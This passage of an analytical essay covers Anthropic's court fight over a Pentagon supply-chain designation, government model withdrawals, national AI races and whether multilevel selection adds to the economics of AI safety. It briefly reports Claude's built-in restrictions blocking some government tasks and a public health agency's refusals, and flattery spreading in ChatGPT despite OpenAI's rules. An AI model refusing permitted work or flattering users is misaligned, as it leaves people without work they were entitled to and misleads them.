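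Hegseth made the designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled against it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas gave the majority's reasons.

| | California court | Washington appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or manipulation the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
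| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Whether Anthropic could interfere with military work | It has no access to Claude once the military has installed it | Restrictions built into Claude had already blocked some tasks for government users |
| Result | The designation, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott were unlawful | The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

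The courts disagree partly because the two laws are worded differently and partly because they view the Pentagon's motive differently. Lin noted that a senior Pentagon official had written to Anthropic the day after the designation that a deal was "very close", which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage the military. Katsas relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. According to Lin, Anthropic told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use.

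On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse expected it to agree, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but the wider ban and boycott remain blocked.

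The effect on selection between developers depends heavily on how far the exclusion reaches. Suppose a developer earns 2% of its revenue from the Pentagon and another 20% from companies that also work for the Pentagon. Losing only the Pentagon's business would reduce its revenue by 2%, but it could lose 22% if those companies also had to stop all dealings with it, as Hegseth ordered.

It is unclear how much business Anthropic lost because of the designation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Lin, however, described the billions as losses Anthropic feared in 2026 if the full restrictions took effect, and blocked those restrictions within a month. One partner did replace Claude with a competitor's model for work with the US drug regulator, and more than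 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

The harm the Pentagon claims is also mostly feared rather than observed. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. The recorded refusals are less dramatic. In one, a public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

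In this dispute, the higher level penalised a company's restraint. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A developer that keeps such limits therefore loses military business to those that accept the Pentagon's terms. Other companies may also drop their limits to avoid the same treatment, which would be transmission change.

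The government has a serious argument that voters elect a president to command the armed forces and don't elect the managers of AI companies. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, the judges contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the military's need for AI during a conflict. But the Pentagon could have bought from someone else without punishing Anthropic, and Lin said it was free to do so. The argument about elections supports changing suppliers much better than it supports the contractor boycott.

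"Good for the country" can mean good for its citizens or good for its ability to compete with other countries. If autonomous weapons are unreliable, the limit on them might make the military stronger, and selection between countries could favour it. The limit on surveillance protects Americans from their own government. That may be very valuable to them without helping the United States outcompete other countries, so selection between countries gives it little support.

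### Two models off the market for 19 days

A government can also remove a model version from the market directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order that month had created a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

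In Boudry and Friederich's terms, the government was acting as a breeder. It could change what people used much faster than customers could by switching. Nineteen days is about 5% of a year, so the direct loss of sales was probably modest, but it fell on one developer while rivals could keep selling.

The lesson a developer draws from such an intervention depends on why the government chose those models. The withdrawal covered both Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and the less restricted Mythos 5, so it did not reward Anthropic for adding the safeguards. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose details of the framework. If developers don't know the criteria, they may conclude that good relations with officials matter more than safety, and government selection could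 then favour political skill.

The public benefit of the withdrawal is uncertain. Temporary removal can prevent harm if someone uses the time to find and fix a dangerous fault. Without a public account of what changed before 1 July, outsiders can't tell whether that happened or whether the models were largely unchanged when they returned.

### National races and shared safety

Rivalry between countries can make AI less safe for everyone. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two countries with unknown capabilities between 0 and 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5 if each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster. The winner's AI then causes a disaster half the time. If each considered the other's victory only half as bad as a disaster, both would choose full safety. The model is very simple, but it shows how believing that the other side must not win can make a disaster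 more likely.

The House chairmen's proposals contain a conflict of this kind. The chairmen warn that the latest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese developer under US trade restrictions, can build complete cyberattack tools without help. An American developer reported in September that the model was about as good at this as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

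The same would be true of an equally capable American open-weight model. It could benefit the United States by giving American companies an alternative to Chinese suppliers, but it could also make the world less safe by giving attackers everywhere another powerful model to download. American developers could reduce this risk by leaving the most dangerous abilities out of open models, though companies might then prefer Chinese models that have them.

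People who want their country to lead reply that a country with a large lead can slow down without falling behind, and can demand safety measures in return for access to its chips and models. A country that trails, they argue, has less to offer and may have to accept rules that others write. Amodei similarly argues that a careful company has more influence at the frontier.

The first part of this reply depends on how long the lead is. If the United States leads by five months in cyber capabilities, as the comparison with Zhipu suggests, a delay like the six weeks that Anthropic announced in November would use up more than a quarter of that lead. Several such delays would eliminate it unless China also slowed down. The second part requires the leading country to want common rules. A lead gives it leverage, but also a reason to avoid limits that would apply mainly to itself. Access to a large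 market can also give leverage without a technical lead, as the European Union has shown by writing rules for the largest AI developers, most of which are American or Chinese.

### Why selection cannot protect the world

Suppose one country pays for research that makes AI safer everywhere. Its rivals benefit as much as it does, so the benefit doesn't help it outgrow them, just as a careful developer gained no share when its rival benefited equally from public trust. Selection among countries therefore cannot favour a benefit that all countries share equally, however large, and it works against any country that pays for one.

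A country might still decide to pay. Imagine three countries that each have an income of 100. One spends 1 on safety research that is worth 2 to each of them, so it ends up with 101 and the others with 102. All three are better off, so a government that cares about its citizens' income should fund the research even if no other country contributes. But the funder's share of world income falls slightly, from 33.3% to 33.1%. A government that cares only about its position relative to its rivals would refuse, and selection would also work against the funder because it depends on relative growth.

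Selection also cannot act at the level of whole worlds, because there is no population of worlds. The myxoma virus could become milder only because it had many rabbits to infect. If a deadly strain had killed the only rabbit, no milder strain in another rabbit could have taken over. Likewise, if AI destroyed human civilisation, no safer civilisation would replace it and pass on its institutions. Even if good institutions saved our world, they would not have spread by outgrowing those of less careful worlds.

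Countries can still learn from accidents that the world survives. They can copy each other's laws and agree on limits before a disaster happens. All of these would be transmission change, and they require people to recognise a danger before selection removes those who ignore it.

### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. As The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

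Companies therefore give up very little by signing, which probably helped attract rivals. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of how a developer will behave when safety hurts its business. The shared alerts may be the most useful part, because a warning about a fault in one company's system can help others avoid the same fault, and the company that sends it loses little.

The absence of the two leading countries from the agreement weakens, but doesn't refute, the claim that leaders will use their leverage to set common rules. Either country might prefer a stricter agreement or direct talks with the other. But an agreement that leaves out both cannot stop a race between them.

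Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Unlike the Paris Call, his proposal has a deadline. The UN includes both the United States and China, but Guterres cannot make either accept limits.

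Independent oversight could matter more than the deadline. A country that would restrain its developers if its rivals did the same needs a way to check that they are. Careful companies face the same difficulty under Anthropic's 2026 policy. Inspectors trusted by rival countries could do the checking, but they would need access to data centres and unreleased models, which governments increasingly treat as matters of national security.

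## Whether multilevel selection adds anything to the economics of externalities and public goods

Economists have studied externalities and public goods for a century, mostly without mentioning selection. A country that funds safety research for everyone provides a public good, and a developer whose model endangers outsiders creates an externality. If economics already explains both, the concept of multilevel selection may be unnecessary.

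### The case that economics is enough

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed making people pay for the harm they cause others. Suppose skipping tests before a release would save a developer $10 million but cause $30 million of expected harm to the public. A charge of $30 million would make testing the cheaper choice. To set the charge, the government has to estimate the harm, but it doesn't need a theory of how AI companies evolve.

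Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties to an externality could sometimes settle it themselves. Vromen (2012), in *Challenging the Libertarian Mind*, explains that Coase saw the harm as reciprocal. A factory's smoke costs the farmer next door money, and preventing the smoke costs the factory money. If the two can negotiate at negligible cost, both have an incentive to agree on an efficient solution. An AI developer can't negotiate with millions of strangers whom its model might endanger, which is one reason the public often isn't compensated for such harm.

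Paul Samuelson showed in 1954 that a public good is worth providing when its total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost, and in 1965 Mancur Olson explained why groups often fail to provide such goods. Suppose a set of safety tests costs $10 million and is worth $3 million to each of five developers. The tests are worth $15 million to the group, but no developer would pay for them alone. If one developer were so large that the tests were worth $12 million to it, it would pay for them, and the others would benefit for free. Olson therefore expected small groups with a dominant member to be better at providing public goods than large groups of equals.

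Economists also have theories of selection. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever they intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the remaining travellers will be, even though none of them chose the road for its petrol stations.

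Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this idea in 1982 by studying routines, the established ways a firm does things. Van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009), in *A Group Selection Perspective on Economic Behavior, Institutions and Organizations*, point out that a routine depends on many employees used to working together. No one, including the boss, knows everything the firm needs to keep running. Firms with better routines tend to grow, so a theory of selection among AI developers would not be new to economics.

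The Price equation doesn't settle the question, because it holds for any data. Andersen's *Population thinking and evolutionary economic analysis* describes the equation's division of change into parts as a way to account for evolution and a starting point for explaining it. The explanation must come from elsewhere, such as a theory of what customers want.

Finally, unlike genes, companies plan. A developer can read a draft law and change its own tests before the law passes. Van den Bergh and Gowdy want economists to use group selection, but they accept that planning produces changes that are not evolutionary. They describe two theories of how organisations change. In one, existing firms rarely alter their structure, so an industry changes when new firms replace old ones. In the other, existing firms adapt. Four leading AI companies weakened or dropped their promises to pause without being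 replaced, which fits the second theory.

This is a strong case. Economics also provides a way to decide how much to spend on safety, which selection theory lacks. Selection theory can predict that careful developers will shrink, but it gives no basis for judging whether that is bad.

### Elk and hockey players

The best-known attempt to bring Darwin into this subject is the economist Robert Frank's 2011 book *The Darwin Economy*. A bull elk with bigger antlers wins more fights over mates, but once every bull has them, none has an advantage and all are easier for wolves to catch in dense woods. Frank finds the same pattern among people. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, reproduced on Farnam Street, in which hockey players who are free to choose always skate without helmets. Players see and hear better that way, but the advantage disappears when everyone does it, so a rule requiring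 helmets can benefit them all.

In a Taipei Times column (2009), Frank applied this to money managers who attract investors by taking hidden risks. When they all do so, none gains an advantage, but a financial crisis becomes more likely. AI developers that cut testing to release a model first are in a similar position if customers care mainly about who is ahead.

Vromen objects that economists don't need Darwin to see this, because they had long known that self-interest can leave everyone worse off. Frank seems to partly agree. In *Sorry Adam Smith, the Father of Economics is Charles Darwin. Here's Why*, he told his coauthor David Sloan Wilson that his prediction that Darwin would replace Smith as the father of economics was "just a cheap marketing tactic", although he thought he could defend the prediction. When Wilson suggested that formal economics has trouble with relative advantage,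 Frank answered that economists can simply add a person's rank to a standard model, and that he had built such models himself.

Slate's *Libertarians With Antlers* (2011) objects to Frank's biology. Frank contrasts antlers with the speed of gazelles, which he thinks helps the species as well as the individual. But a fast gazelle also benefits at the expense of slower ones, because the cheetah catches them instead. The article also calls Frank's economics implicitly group-selectionist, because he wants taxes that serve society as a whole. That seems wrong, since no team outgrows another in the helmet example. The players agree on a rule and change their behaviour, which would count as transmission change in the Price equation.

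A review from the Cato Institute accepts the argument for a helmet rule but denies that it justifies government action, because players join a hockey league voluntarily. AI developers could form a similar league with its own safety rules. But hockey players who vote for a helmet rule protect themselves, while developers would have much less reason to adopt a rule that protects only the public. The analogy works better for accidents that would also hurt developers by damaging the whole industry's reputation.

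Frank's book is about competition at one level, and the remedies it proposes are taxes and rules. It is good evidence that relative position matters in economics, but it doesn't show that economists need the concept of selection between groups.

### A subsidy for careful products

In the example with developers A and B, careful use made up 80% of use at A and 20% at B. At each developer, its growth factor was 0.2 lower than that of careless use, but the overall share of careful use still rose from 50% to 52.9%.

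Suppose a government subsidy raises the growth factor of every careful unit by 0.2. All of A's units now have a factor of 1.8 and all of B's have 1.2. The careful share stays at 80% in A and 20% in B, and the overall share rises to 56.0%. In the Price equation, the within-developer term rises from −0.032 to zero and the between-developer term from 0.072 to 0.090.

An economist would also subsidise careful products, because their makers bear a cost while other products benefit. Pigou's rule might even suggest a subsidy larger than the 0.2 that is enough to cancel careful products' disadvantage. One more careful unit raises its developer's careful share by a percentage point, which adds 0.01 to the growth factor of each of the developer's 100 units, or 1.0 in total.

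An economist would ask why anyone needs a subsidy here, since the developer keeps the whole benefit of a careful reputation. An entirely careful developer would have a growth factor of 1.8, compared with 1.0 for an entirely careless one, so managers who wanted their company to grow would make every version careful without a subsidy. The selection calculation gives a different answer because it assumes that versions compete for users and nobody intervenes.

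The better assumption depends on the company. OpenAI's managers chose the flattering version of GPT-4o, but they relied heavily on test users' preferences and so let selection among versions determine the result. In a company like that, the economist's model of a single decision-maker would be misleading even though someone was in charge.

### Changing only the differences between developers

Now keep the costs and benefits fixed, along with the average careful share of 50%, and change only how much A and B differ.

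| Careful share at A and B | Overall careful share afterwards | With a subsidy of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| 60% and 40% | 47.1% | 50.7% |
| 80% and 20% | 52.9% | 56.0% |
| 100% and 0% | 64.3% | 66.7% |

Total use grows from 200 to 280 in every case without the subsidy and to 300 in every case with it. But careful use loses share in the first two rows and gains share in the last two. The average cost and benefit of being careful are not enough to predict which will happen.

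*Generalizing the core design principles for the efficacy of groups* (Wilson, Ostrom and Cox, 2013) includes such differences in its list of factors that decide whether selection between groups outweighs selection within them.

An economic model with one typical firm would miss this, because that firm would always be 50% careful and the answer would always be 46.4%. Van den Bergh and Gowdy criticise mainstream economics for relying on such representative agents. Their criticism is fair to the simplest textbook account of externalities, but not to all of economics. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) surveys the work that followed from Alchian's idea.

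A good economic model of entry, exit and sorting would give exactly the numbers in the table. It would need each developer's mix of products, customers' response to its reputation, and the disadvantage of careful products within the company. Calculating market shares from these involves the same arithmetic as the multilevel calculation, so multilevel selection makes the same prediction as the best economic model. Its contribution is to identify in advance that the modeller must not average away the variation between developers.

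Wilson and colleagues go further. They describe neoclassical economics as centred on the idea that self-interested decisions by and large produce the best results, and present evolutionary theory as the alternative. But Pigou, Samuelson and Olson all studied cases in which self-interest fails. Ostrom found her eight principles for managing shared resources by studying real communities and using game theory, and van den Bergh and Gowdy noted in 2009 that nobody had yet applied group selection to that research. So the principles, including the rising penalties that *From Firms to Computation* put into a formula, don't depend on multilevel selection. The theory may still add a reason to expect them to work for other kinds of groups.

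### Gaining less than one's rivals

Wilson and colleagues make a stronger point when they distinguish absolute from relative success. They retell a folk tale in which a genie grants a man one wish, on the condition that his neighbour gets double. The man asks to lose an eye, so that his neighbour will lose both. An economist would usually expect a self-interested person to ask for money and not mind the neighbour's larger fortune.

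The difference matters when companies merge. Suppose six equal developers share the benefit of public trust, with the same costs and benefits as before, and none of them is careful. A developer that becomes entirely careful raises the industry's careful share by a sixth. Each of its units gains about 0.17 and loses 0.2, so the change isn't worth making. If the six merge in pairs, one that becomes careful raises the share by a third. Each of its units then gains 0.33 and still loses 0.2, so a company that cares about its own growth will become careful, as Olson's point about large members implies.

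But the careful developer still loses share, because its two rivals gain 0.33 and pay nothing. Whether that matters depends on what a company needs to survive. In Alchian's account, positive profits are enough, so the careful developer can survive while others grow faster. But if investors and chip suppliers favour the fastest-growing developer, a profitable company could still fall too far behind to train a leading model.

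A merger can also reduce careful use. If A and B merged and their versions kept competing for users, all the versions would share one reputation. The careful share would fall to 46.4% instead of rising to 52.9%, because a careful developer could no longer outgrow a careless one. If the merged company's managers instead set one policy for every version, they would make them all careful, and the merger would help. They would also have to decide whose testing rules to keep. Theories of externalities don't cover that choice, and selection theory offers little help. Van den Bergh and Gowdy mention a rule suggested by Marx, that conquerors adopt the culture of the conquered more often than the reverse, but a rule about empires is weak evidence for what software companies would do.

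### Markets inside an industry

Economists have benefited from the biologists' method of separating levels. Studies of productivity usually find that the movement of workers and other resources between firms contributes little to growth, although one study attributed 85% of US manufacturing productivity growth between 1977 and 1982 to this movement. In *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, Holm (2014) points out that the economists' usual method slightly generalises the Price equation but handles industries within an economy poorly.

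Holm added selection among industries as a separate level, using Danish data for 1992 to 2010. Workers were moving from manufacturing to services, where output per worker is lower. This partly hid the movement of workers towards more productive firms within each industry, so the usual method underestimated selection among firms.

The same thing could happen in AI. Suppose careful developers have 60 of 100 units in the business market and 20 of 100 in the consumer market. In the business market, careful developers grow by a factor of 1.2 and careless ones by 1.0. In the consumer market, the factors are 1.7 and 1.5. Careful developers gain share in both markets, reaching 64.3% and 22.1%. But their overall share falls from 40.0% to 39.8%, because the market where they are weak grows faster. A calculation with only one level would show almost no selection among developers, and an official who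 relied on it might wrongly conclude that customers don't reward care.

An economist could find this by examining each market separately. Holm objects that economists had usually combined such results using fairly arbitrary weights, whereas the Price equation supplies weights that add up correctly. This modest improvement in accounting changed a real result. Holm also found tentative evidence that selection among firms is stronger in recessions. If that holds for AI, careful and careless developers could both grow for years and then fare very differently when funding becomes scarce.

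### Common standards and staff who move

Suppose a common standard requires every developer to make at least 60% of its use careful. B has to convert 40 careless units to careful ones, so the overall careful share rises from 50% to 70%, much more than selection achieved in any of the earlier cases with an 80% and a 20% developer. The economic explanation is better here, because the gain comes from a rule that binds everyone.

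The standard also narrows the gap between A and B to 20 percentage points, so competition between them does little to promote careful use. Without further enforcement, the overall share of careful use would fall to 67.9% in the next period, and B's share would fall to 56.8%, below the minimum. A regulator therefore could not rely on customers to sustain careful use once the standard had raised everyone's level.

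A strict standard can also spread because people choose it. Van den Bergh and Gowdy cite an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose between a group that could punish free riders and one that could not. Most avoided the group with punishment at first, but eventually everyone joined it. Van den Bergh and Gowdy treat this as selection among institutions. An economist could explain it just as well by saying that people moved to the group where they expected to do better. In either case, the people who joined benefited from doing so, which would not be true of people adopting a standard that protects only outsiders.

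Staff movement between employers is a better test of what selection theory adds. To an economist, it mainly spreads know-how and matches people with jobs, and neither effect implies that careful companies will grow faster or slower. Selection theory predicts that random moves will weaken selection between developers, while moves that sort people by their priorities will strengthen it. In the table above, narrowing the gap from 80% and 20% to 60% and 40% turns a gain for careful use into a loss.

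This prediction could fail if new employees adopt the habits of the company they join. Van den Bergh and Gowdy argue that cultural differences can survive substantial migration for this reason. A researcher would therefore have to measure developers' safety practices directly rather than infer them from where their staff used to work.

### Forbidden traits and new companies

Flattery spread in ChatGPT although OpenAI's rules forbade it. A simple model of externalities, in which someone compares costs and benefits and then chooses, can describe the harm to a user's friends but can't explain how a forbidden trait spread. Alchian's theory can explain this, because in it the market keeps what succeeds, whatever anyone intended. The episode is therefore a good argument for studying selection, but explaining it doesn't require more than one level.

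Economists already study why employees leave to found competitors and how well the new companies do. Multilevel selection adds the question of whether careful companies give rise to more of these spin-offs than careless ones, which nobody can yet answer.

Van den Bergh and Gowdy offer their applications to economics as research questions. They acknowledge that no model includes all the mechanisms of group selection and that nobody has worked out how to tell those mechanisms apart in data. They also report that several respected biologists still see fundamental problems with group selection. In the table below, "economics" means the standard theory of externalities and public goods. A richer economic model could often match the answers in the third column.

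| Question | Economics | Multilevel selection | What would tell them apart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a subsidy that covers the cost of care work? | Yes, developers switch once care pays | Yes, but further gains depend on differences between developers | Whether developers convert products quickly or careful products slowly gain users | Economics is enough to design the subsidy |
| Do differences between developers matter if average costs and benefits stay the same? | No, if the model has one typical firm | Yes | Changes in careful use in markets with the same average but different gaps | Selection adds a quantity to measure, which a good model of varied firms would also need |
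| Do mergers make products more careful? | Yes, because a larger company keeps more of the benefit | No, if versions still compete for users | Whether the merged company sets one safety policy | Economics if managers decide, selection if user numbers do |
| Do common safety standards work? | Yes, they stop free riding | Yes, but competition then adds little above the minimum | Whether developers above the minimum drift down towards it | Economics explains the main gain, and selection warns against relaxing enforcement |
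| Does staff mobility affect how much care spreads? | No clear prediction | Random moves hinder it and sorting helps | Whether safety practices converge as more staff move, and whether careful developers then gain less | Selection adds a real prediction, still untested |
| Can a trait spread that managers forbid? | Not if managers control every trait | Yes | Whether the trait declines when managers stop choosing versions by user numbers | Selection is necessary, but one level is enough |
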